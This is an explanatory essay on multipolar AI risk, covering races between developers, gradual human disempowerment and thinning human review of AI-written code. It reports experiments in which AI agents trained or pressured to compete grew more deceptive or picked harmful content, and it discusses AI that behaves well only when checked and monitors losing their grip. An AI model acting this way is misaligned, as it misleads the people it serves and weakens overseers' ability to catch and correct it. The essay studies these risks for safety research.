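The pollution example would count as conflict in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which uses the word for any case in which agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for the others. The paper distinguishes conflict from miscoordination, in which agents fail despite sharing a goal, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete. Aligning each system with its owner would affect the three differently.

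| Failure | Example from Hammond and colleagues | Would better alignment with each owner help? |
|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | One model learned American driving rules and another learned Indian ones. Together they failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. | Not much. The models already wanted the same thing and needed a shared rule. |
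| **Conflict** | Models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced ones avoided ruining the resource only 54% of the time. | Not by itself, if the owners' interests differ. |
| **Collusion** | Profit margins rose by 28% in some German petrol markets with two competitors after stations adopted pricing software. | Only if the AIs are working against their owners. Here the owners profit and drivers pay. |

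Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating with and predicting each other, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its own side's interests. This challenges the expectation that aligned systems will make the remaining problems easy to solve, although the fishery and driving experiments used models that are now old.

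### Nearly aligned, a million times over

Critch's own answer to Christiano was that alignment is a matter of degree. He pictures company boards each giving up a little of their AI's alignment for speed, for example by dropping regular check-ins, while wishing the others would stop. Each AI stays aligned enough for its owners to keep using it. Critch thinks it is unsafe to treat "nearly aligned" as "aligned", because small shortfalls add up over many decisions.

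Critch had already worked out an example in 2020. Suppose people use AI for some operation a million times, and any one failure could cause a catastrophe. If each operation has the same chance *p* of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that all are safe is *p*^1,000,000. Critch calculated that even a 55% chance of avoiding catastrophe requires *p* to be about 99.99994%.

| Chance that each operation is safe | Chance that all million are safe |
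|---|---|
| 99.99% | Practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 37% |
| 99.99994% | 55% |
| 99.99999% | 90% |

The calculation is correct but probably overstates how reliable each operation must be. Failures may be correlated, as they may be among AIs trained by similar methods. If all million operations run on one system, a 55% chance that it has no fatal flaw could be enough. Also, few operations could kill everyone on their own, because people and other AIs can often repair the damage.

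Critch also gives a version for harms that accumulate, such as pollution. It fits the Production Web better, since no single deal uses up the world's oxygen. If a million operations must do less than 100 units of damage in total, each may do at most 0.0001 units on average. (Critch writes 0.00001, which is ten times stricter than necessary.) An AI could stay within that limit in almost every decision its owners examine and still do more than 100 units of damage in total.

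Christiano accepts that alignment comes in degrees, but he does not accept that these AIs fall only slightly short. He considers an AI that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want a central example of misalignment. The disagreement may depend on whether small errors grow or shrink. A nearly aligned AI might want to find and correct its remaining faults, in which case its alignment would improve with time. Critch mentions this possibility but doubts that it applies to many systems, partly because whether an AI is close enough to aligned may depend on how the other people affected choose to bargain.

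### What it costs to care about people

Critch's argument also depends on competition rewarding companies for caring less about people. Christiano thinks the reward is far too small to matter. In his example, everyone else saves 99% of their income, while you save 95% and spend the rest on things you value. He says your share of the economy would fall by only about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

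A simple model gives an even milder result. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income its owner saves. While total wealth grows 10,000-fold, the wealth of someone who saves a fraction *s* grows by a factor of 10,000^(*s*/0.99), so they keep 10,000^(*s*/0.99 − 1) of their original share of the world's wealth.

| Share of income saved | Part of original share kept | Growth in own wealth |
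|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 80% | 17% | 1,700-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10-fold |

So the share an owner loses depends on how much a burden slows growth, and for how long. In this model, someone whose wealth grows about 7.5% more slowly than everyone else's loses half their share by the end, and someone whose wealth grows 20% more slowly loses more than four fifths. A company that gives away 20% of its wealth once, and then grows as fast as its rivals, keeps 80% of its share permanently. An expensive safety test before launch may therefore do a company less harm in the long run than a small delay in every decision.

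Looking after people could easily be cheap. Once your income has grown 20-fold, 5% of it buys as much as all of it did at the start. Christiano points out that taxes also transfer far more from high savers to low savers than this kind of competition does, though he allows that companies might move to low-tax places.

But the result depends on people saving much more than they do now. Christiano puts today's global savings rate at about 25%. If people kept saving at that rate while automated companies saved 99%, the people's share would fall to about a thousandth. They would still be ten times richer than before, which would be fine if they needed only food and houses at today's prices, but much less comfortable if the companies could outbid them for land or ignore their property rights. Christiano thinks such competition would do harm mainly through war or a race to claim resources in space.

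Critch agrees that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worries about the early years, when ruthless companies might pull ahead quickly. Suppose that waiting for human decisions halves a company's growth rate. By the time the economy has grown only tenfold, that company has lost about two thirds of its share of the economy. Neither Critch nor Christiano had measurements of such losses, and the savings example doesn't provide any. But the example does suggest that feeding and housing people is a much smaller handicap than keeping them in charge of fast-moving businesses.

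### Copying whatever is winning

Critch later described another way for a small advantage to grow. In his scenario, two cultures have powerful AI, and both want to preserve human values. Within one of them, a group emerges that cares more about efficient business than about those values. Shulman expected leaders to respond to a visible danger by meeting and agreeing on limits, but this change is too subtle to prompt that. The group's companies do slightly better than others. People in the second culture want more influence to protect what they value, and the easiest way to get it is to copy those companies or invest in them. The efficient group's practices then spread through both cultures, although each step looks sensible to the people who take it.

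Copying can matter much more than the original difference in growth. Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year, and so grows 10,000-fold in about 35 years. Owners who save 95% while others save 99% would keep 69% of their share. If they also moved 5% of their remaining wealth each year into companies run the efficient way, only about 11% of their original share would still be managed their own way.

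Christiano asked why the efficient group would get ahead, given that people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future. He also questioned Critch's claim that production-minded companies in rival countries would cooperate especially well. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money, and competition would drive it out of business. Critch answered that heavily automated companies might be faster and more creative negotiators, and so reach deals that their slower owners could not. That could be true of some deals, but he gave no concrete example of companies cooperating this way.

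A further difficulty for Critch is that someone who buys shares in an efficient company still owns part of its profits and can spend them on whatever they value. Investing in the winner does no harm as long as the winner obeys its owners. For the mechanism to end in disaster, either the companies must stop answering to their investors or the people who run them must stop caring whether humanity survives. Critch includes the second possibility, and says that the efficient group's technology is aligned with its members. Aligning individual systems better would not prevent that kind of disaster, since the AIs would already be doing what their owners wanted.

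### Models trained to win

Experiments can test one part of this argument, whether training an AI to beat its competitors makes it behave worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. ("Moloch" is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competition that everyone hates but nobody can stop.) The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people choosing between two messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

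The table gives results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

| Model and task | Win rate against the original model | Messages with misrepresentation or disinformation, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9%, then 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3%, then 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7%, then 7.2% |
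| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1%, then 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7%, then 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8%, then 5.5% |

Training usually made the models less honest, but in most cases the change was small. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The paper's opening summary also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. For example, it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained with the first method and the rise from Llama trained with the second.

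The gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The harms were less consistent. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. The models again learned to win, and misrepresentation in sales pitches and populist language in campaign messages again increased. But disinformation in the election messages did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. How dishonest a model becomes seems to depend on what its audience rewards. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers may also punish false claims that simulated customers cannot check.

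Later experiments have looked at similar behaviour in other markets. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses and emailed each other. Nothing in the design encouraged them to lie, but a classifier marked 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send such emails when their stock was low or after receiving one. More capable models were no better or worse than others, and the rate fell as the simulations went on, so competition did not make the agents steadily less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that agents rewarded only for getting good deals became more deceptive. Their language stayed bland, but they pushed for deals that would leave the other side worse off than walking away. When both bargainers were trained this way together, their combined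 result was worse.

Dishonesty would spread through competition only if it helped systems win, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents lied more after being told they could deceive, but they did not win more often. Those agents did not adapt, however, and according to the paper's subtitle, deception wins once agents evolve.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, had ten models choose internet memes to invest in, some of them harmful. When an agent's survival in the market depended on its earnings, it chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. The agents did this from the first round, without waiting to see whether they were losing. But in tournaments, the agents that chose fewer harmful memes finished higher overall, so the pressure to survive made agents behave worse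 even where this didn't improve their results. Sakib and colleagues set the payoffs themselves, so the tournaments can't show what real markets would reward.

In a version of the experiment especially relevant to systems that serve owners, Sakib and colleagues asked three of the models to advise a client instead of investing for themselves. The models became more open about the harm but recommended harmful memes about 9 percentage points more often than they had chosen them for themselves.

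These experiments show that competition can make AI agents treat outsiders worse while they pursue what their owners asked for. They don't show that the effect keeps growing until people lose control, as it does in the Production Web. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) also suggests that such a process may be less robust than Critch fears. In its experiments, AI-run firms undercut each other until the market collapsed, and larger models were not reliably better at avoiding this. The researchers then trained a fairly small model to keep prices stable. A single firm using it steadied the market, and even competitors without the training benefited. But they trained it against opponents that never changed, so it might fail against firms that learned to exploit it. A company would also need a reason to pay for such an agent when its rivals share the benefit.

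## How human oversight can erode without a rebellious system

The companies in Critch's Production Web end up beyond anyone's control, but their boards never face a rebellion. In his account, each board gives up control voluntarily. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors' comments keep it closer to what they want. After a while, the directors decide that these "alignment check-ins" are slow and bureaucratic and are making the company uncompetitive, so they tell the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. The boards never manage to negotiate an end to this. (Critch mentions antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.)

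Christiano still calls this AI misaligned. In his view, an AI is misaligned if it takes your property and won't return it when you ask, and you can prevent this only by checking so often that the AI can never act quickly. An AI is also misaligned if it behaves well only when you can check, knowing that its other actions will lead to your death. Critch thinks the main failure is between the boards, which would all have been better off if they had kept the check-ins.

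Christiano and Critch may be describing different AIs. Under Christiano's definition, an honest mistake doesn't make an AI misaligned. An AI chief executive that misjudges what the board would say about a new factory is still aligned, and more check-ins would help. It is misaligned if it knows the board would object and builds the factory anyway because nobody will ask. Critch's story seems to begin with an AI that makes honest mistakes and end with something much closer to one that knowingly does what the board would reject.

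Critch and Christiano also disagree about whether companies will fix this themselves. Critch expects companies to work hard to make their systems obey, so he would rather have the next researcher study how companies can bargain. Christiano expects many customers to be fairly happy with a misaligned system that seems to do good work and passes the best audits people can follow. If he is right, commercial pressure could leave systems far from safe.

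### What a check costs

Another participant suggested that the dispute depends on how hard the check-ins are. If one team can do them in a couple of days, the AI starts out only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If they take a large fraction of the human effort needed to train the AI, Christiano's description fits better. The participant guessed that Christiano expects checks to become much harder as AIs become more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a company that has to compete.

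Suppose a company's board checks its AI each time the AI finishes a set amount of work, and the AI waits during the check. The table shows how much of the company's time is spent waiting.

| Length of each check | AI does the work in 30 days | AI does the work in 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| **2 days** | 6% | 67% |
| **20 days** | 40% | 95% |

A two-day check adds little delay while the AI is slow, but once the AI is thirty times faster, the same check takes up most of the company's time. Alignment research could help by producing AIs that people can check quickly or leave alone for longer. An agreement between company boards could also help, because no company falls behind if they all accept the delay.

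A board also uses checks to find out whether its AI needs correcting. Even if the AI is perfectly aligned, the board can't know that without expensive testing, and a rival that skips the testing may get ahead. So boards would still be under pressure to drop checks if developers had solved alignment, although dropping them would do much less harm.

Critch may overstate this pressure. A later reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* objected that its stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates too much. A company with loyal customers could probably keep its two-day check for years, though perhaps not if its rivals moved thirty times faster.

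### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove most people's influence over companies and governments without any sudden jump in ability or any plan by the AIs. According to the paper, institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

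In the economy, a café sells you coffee because you have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI does the same work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make what people want. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a few years of rising wages wouldn't show that workers were safe. The change could also start early, because people who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to train for it.

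People might still become richer in this economy while losing their say in what it produces. In a worse version, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities even though total output is enormous.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from taxes on people's work. A crackdown that makes everyone work a quarter less costs it 20 units. If AI companies later supply 95 of the 100, the same crackdown costs it just over 1 unit. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. Governments also depend on police and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force perfectly aligned with the government would not refuse, so in this respect better alignment could make citizens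 less safe.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs have always spread through people, which limits how harmful they can become, because a belief that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. If AIs write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without doing people any good. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a short prompt can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so this is only weak evidence that culture can carry on without people.

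Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on government to rescue people from a bad economy, or on the economy to rescue them from a bad government, can backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people come to depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on changing laws and opinions, as tobacco companies did for decades. To the objection that people would notice the process and stop it, Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might notice, but they would be trying to resist through governments and media that were under the same pressure.

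According to Kulveit and colleagues, all this could happen while each AI successfully pursues the goals it was given, so aligning individual systems with their designers is not enough. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Their partial remedies include measuring how many major company decisions AIs make, taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, and developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests. The delegates would have to be aligned too, so the paper doesn't show that aligning individual systems is unimportant.

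### Would people with aligned AIs see it coming?

Critics answered that people could ask their AIs what was going to happen. A shareholder could ask whether a proposed change would leave her without control of the company, and vote against it if so. This argument assumes only that people want to keep their own power, whereas Shulman's version assumed that governments would agree with each other. The AIs could still make almost every decision, as long as people chose how to spend the profits.

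Kulveit replied that leaders have less freedom than this assumes. A prime minister or chief executive gets money and status partly in return for serving the institution, and an AI inside the institution would serve it too. He doubts that a government's AIs would be loyal to one person, because officials and citizens would fight what amounted to a dictatorship. But AIs loyal to the state in general might leave its human leaders with nothing to do but sign papers. His example is the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name even though the king has lost almost all of his once considerable say in how to spend it.

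A commenter pointed out that British kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't entirely help the critics, because Charles I lost even though he saw the threat to his power and had an army to defend it.

The strongest support for Kulveit's side comes from competition. A defender of the paper imagined two teams of people and AIs, of which only the more powerful will survive the week. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other adds the condition that people must stay in charge. The first team probably wins, but its people may no longer be in charge, even though its AI did exactly what they asked. A critic rightly asked why only one team should survive. The story fits a war much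 better than a market, because in ordinary trade the second team might just grow a little more slowly, as in Christiano's savings example.

Leaders may also give up power knowingly. Another defender imagined someone who accepts a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes everything. If enough people accept such deals, others may have to do the same to keep up. Honest advice wouldn't prevent this, since these leaders already know what they are giving up and don't mind.

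The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to aligned AIs might be very good for people, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He also asks whether society could deal with gradual problems as they appear, whereas the danger of a takeover by AIs, or a coup by people using them, may become obvious too late. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment require either misaligned AI or a small group of people taking power from everyone else, but Kulveit thinks they require neither.

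Davidson's position is persuasive for company owners. If the AIs are aligned with them, it is hard to see why they would let their own power disappear, unless competition was very harsh or they didn't care about the distant future. But most people aren't owners, and a worker who has lost her wages, and whose government no longer needs her taxes or cooperation, gains little from another human still being in charge. For people like her, the argument about labour, taxes and consent holds even if every AI is aligned.

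Owning shares might protect her, since an AI could invest on her behalf. A defender of the paper replied that the law kept most people in the United States and Canada from investing in the leading private AI companies. But that rule would shift wealth towards the people who are allowed to invest, not towards AIs. A more serious problem is theft. Someone who can work will usually survive losing her savings, but she might not if she lived entirely on them, so she would depend much more on a government that protects her property.

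All of this takes time, and people may resist it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, riots or a government that closes data centres. One commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building monuments to AI. Very little would stop her in a country where elections still decide who governs, so people would have to act before elections lost that power.

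### Is oversight already thinning?

Software companies offer an early test, because AI now writes much of their code and they keep records of who reviews it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

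By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **A human review with written comments** | 39% | 21% |
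| **Human approval without comment** | about 50% | about 50% |
| **An AI review** | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes that no person reviewed grew much more than their percentage did. For every 100 changes the company used to handle, about 11 had no human review. It later handled about 310, of which roughly 99 had none. People were reviewing more changes than before, about 211 instead of 89, but were still falling behind.

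This looks much like the two-day check in the table above. Because AI had made writing code so much faster, human review did not have to get much harder to become the bottleneck. He et al. found that AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same developers. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, letting them skip the human queue.

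The reduced review had no obvious effect on code quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, security incidents and problems that make code harder to maintain. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, because different models often choose the same wrong answer.

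The study covered one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on its developers' spending on AI tools. Nothing in the study suggests that its models were misaligned or that managers had lost the power to bring back human review. The study therefore supports the first step of Critch's story, in which a company lets checks lapse because they slow it down, but not the later steps, in which the company can no longer restore them. Perfectly aligned models would have created the same backlog, because there was too much code for the reviewers to check in the time they had.

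Software monitors could replace some of this human attention. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. This is mainly a problem if models are misaligned, because an aligned model would misbehave much less. But a company that can neither read its AI's work nor rely on a monitor has no good way to tell whether its model is aligned.

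## Races, and whether coordination must come before alignment

Checking an AI system and learning how to align one both take time, which developers may not have if a rival could launch next month. Some critics therefore think developers must agree to hold back before anyone can align even one system, which reverses the order in the prerequisite claim. Aligned AI advisers couldn't broker that first agreement, because nobody would have them yet.

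Critch and Krueger list unsafe races among the social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely. Two teams that both know alignment is hard may still move people from safety work to capabilities for fear of losing. Security against theft or accidental release also suffers, because it is difficult to build in a hurry. A team that belongs to a military might even deploy its system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors by force.

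### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

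Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it dislikes the rival's win. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. Once the leader has chosen its safety *s*, the second team has two options:

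1. It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the second team can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
2. It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It can then expect about *s* − Δ.

The second team has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. This matches the formula that Armstrong and his co-authors give with only a short verbal explanation. (If both teams have to choose at the same moment, the leader may get stuck at a lower level, anywhere down to Δ, because the second team is already cutting more than it needs to. The paper uses the safest of these outcomes.)

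With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it chose 0.3, the second team would overtake it with a safety just under 0.1, because that team gains nothing if the leader wins and so prefers even a 10% chance of success. With *e* = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety of 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also average over many races in which each team's capability is random. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

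| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams know all capabilities, *e* = 1** | 67% | 83% |
| **Teams know all capabilities, *e* = 0.5** | 42% | 67% |
| **Teams know no capabilities, *e* = 1** | 50% | 80% |
| **Teams know no capabilities, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 60% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, extra teams add danger because they bring the top two closer together. The average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. More surprisingly, the danger is lower when teams don't know any team's capability, even their own. A team that knows it is almost level with a rival can see that a tiny cut in safety will decide the race, while the same cut only slightly improves the chances of a team that knows nothing.

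### What a faster takeoff changes

A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the delay that complete safety would add to a launch. If that delay is a year, the leader is about ten weeks ahead. If researchers cut the delay to six months, the same ten weeks count as a lead of 0.4, and the leader can be twice as safe. Halving *e* has the same effect. So in this model, quicker alignment and friendlier rivals both let the leader be safer, and neither has to come first.

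But the model assumes that developers know how to make an AI safe and only have to devote enough resources to it. If nobody knows how to align a system, even a team with no rivals can't make it completely safe. Restraint would then only give researchers time to look for a solution. This is the best reply to the claim that coordination must come before alignment. Coordination may have to come first, but alignment would still be necessary.

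Gradual progress may narrow the leading developer's lead, because rivals have time to copy what works and investors have time to fund those rivals. A sudden jump may widen it, since a team that starts ten weeks ahead could be too far ahead to catch ten weeks later. So a gradual takeoff gives developers more attempts at alignment, but it could also leave the leader less time to use them before rivals catch up.

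But a sudden takeoff could also raise *e*, since a rival that might take over the world is much more frightening than one that might take a third of the market. Suppose the leader's lead is 0.1 and *e* is 0.2 in a gradual takeoff, while the lead is 0.5 and *e* is 1 in a sudden one. The leader chooses a safety of 0.5 in both cases, so we can't tell how dangerous the race will be from the speed of takeoff alone.

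A race with a single finishing line describes a sudden takeoff better than a gradual one, in which companies can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

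Suppose two firms start level, and their profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both advance only as fast as safety does. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both do better by holding back once that risk is above about 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that whether they actually hold back also depends on the risk. When it is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing makes sense for neither, so they can hold back without an agreement. In between, it is stable for both firms to race and also for both to hold back, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

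*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three cases in a simpler game. Suppose a player who always takes the unsafe option has a 70% chance of losing everything. Two players who always play safe earn 59 each, and two who always play unsafe earn about 20 each on average. But a safe player facing an unsafe one earns only about 5, so neither of two unsafe players will switch alone. Both players playing safe and both playing unsafe are stable patterns whenever the risk of losing everything is between about 52% and 92%.

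The case for putting coordination first is strongest in this middle range. If each company is willing to hold back as long as the others do, a believable agreement could make everyone safer without any technical breakthrough. Alignment research could also help. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. But they also find that racing can remain stable even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can advance.

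Their result on secrecy is the opposite of the 2013 model's. If firms can hide what they have built until they deploy it, restraint becomes harder to maintain, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is, while firms that can respond to each other can also use it to catch cheats. Real AI companies can respond, so the newer result is probably the better guide to agreements between them.

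An agreement between rivals might not remove all the pressure to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides that pressure into impatience, risk that falls on others, and the contest itself. A company without competitors would still be impatient for profits.

### Does alignment research bring the danger closer?

Critch and Krueger agree that alignment is necessary, writing that it may be viewed as "the first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent AI into society. But they worry that solving it for one system would make races worse by making companies more willing to launch. They distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. A discovery about one system can help researchers understand many systems, but still do harm if companies release thousands of copies of that system before the research on many systems is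 finished. Methods that work only on weaker systems could also create false confidence. For example, turning off a faulty machine is no longer a good plan once it runs a country's food distribution.

Critch put the worry more strongly in 2020. He expects companies to release a system once it is reliable enough. Research that improves reliability would then mostly bring the release forward, without making the released system much safer. Christiano replied that companies weigh several qualities at once, so some of the improvement would reach the finished product. (They were discussing research on keeping AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions, but Critch makes the same complaint about alignment.)

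Suppose a system scores 50 for reliability and 50 for speed, and both scores rise by 10 a year. A breakthrough then adds 20 points of reliability.

| When the company launches | Without the breakthrough | With the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| **Critch: reliability reaches 80** | After 3 years, reliability 80 | After 1 year, reliability 80 |
| **Christiano: reliability plus speed reaches 160** | After 3 years, reliability 80 | After 2 years, reliability 90 |

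Christiano's rule seems closer to how companies behave, since customers care about more than reliability. But even under his rule, the world loses a year in which governments could have negotiated. How much that matters depends on whether they would have done so.

Critch's argument also applies best to faults that a company can see. If misaligned systems pleased customers and passed audits, as Christiano expects some to, a company would launch them anyway. Research that removed the systems' hidden faults would make them safer without changing the launch date. So the worry about deployment applies much more to research on making a chatbot follow instructions than to research on detecting whether it is secretly pursuing something else.

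Another of Critch's own arguments supports alignment research. He thinks governments find it easier to demand something of companies when researchers have shown that it is possible. One commenter applied this to alignment, suggesting that better techniques could give governments grounds to ban products that do things literally nobody wants. Regulators can't require companies to pass a test that doesn't exist, so some alignment work may have to come before effective coordination.

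Critch gives competition priority because in 2021 he put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between cultures this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%. He said both estimates had fallen substantially in about three years, because computer scientists had begun to discuss the harms of their work more openly and governments were pressing the technology industry. That is some support for working on norms and rules, though it is only one person's judgement.

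However, a race to the bottom might kill people by leading companies to release misaligned AIs, which Shulman thought was the main danger of competition. In that case, better alignment would reduce Critch's 10%, so we can't use the two numbers to compare competition with misalignment. The estimates support working on races, but they don't show that this work must come before alignment.

### From alignment research to a halt

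The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has mostly come to put coordination before alignment. It spent most of its first two decades on technical research, but at the end of 2020 it announced that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. In a January 2024 strategy update, it put policy and public communication ahead of research. It considered alignment researchers very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

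Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want an international body to monitor advanced computer chips, and suggest a limit so low that nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

MIRI still believes that powerful AI has to be aligned, but it changed its strategy because it came to think that alignment would take much longer than building the AI. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and alignment needs thirty years of research. Doubling the speed of that research would still finish it ten years too late, while halting AI development for twenty-five years would leave enough time. If alignment needs only six years, making research 20% faster is enough, and a worldwide halt seems excessive for gaining one year. So people who accept every premise of the prerequisite claim can still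 disagree about what to do first, because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

A halt is also vulnerable to races, because each government must believe that the others have stopped, and a secret project becomes more valuable when everyone else has. Better methods may also let developers do more with fewer chips, so the limit on chips might have to keep falling. A halt is more feasible because, as Shulman points out, only a few powers would have to agree, but he was assuming that those powers had AI advisers they could trust.

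### Safety promises with an exit

OpenAI and Anthropic have both allowed for races in their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the danger if a rival had already created it.

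That reasoning is sound when one company follows it, but poor when ten do. If a rival has already created a 10% risk of catastrophe, one more careless company may add only one percentage point. But nine companies reasoning this way could together nearly double the risk.

Such a clause could also discourage rivals from racing, because they know that if they act recklessly, everyone else will be free to stop holding back. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now. But the threat works only if companies can see who has stopped holding back, and OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival releases a system, which the rival may already have been using internally for months.

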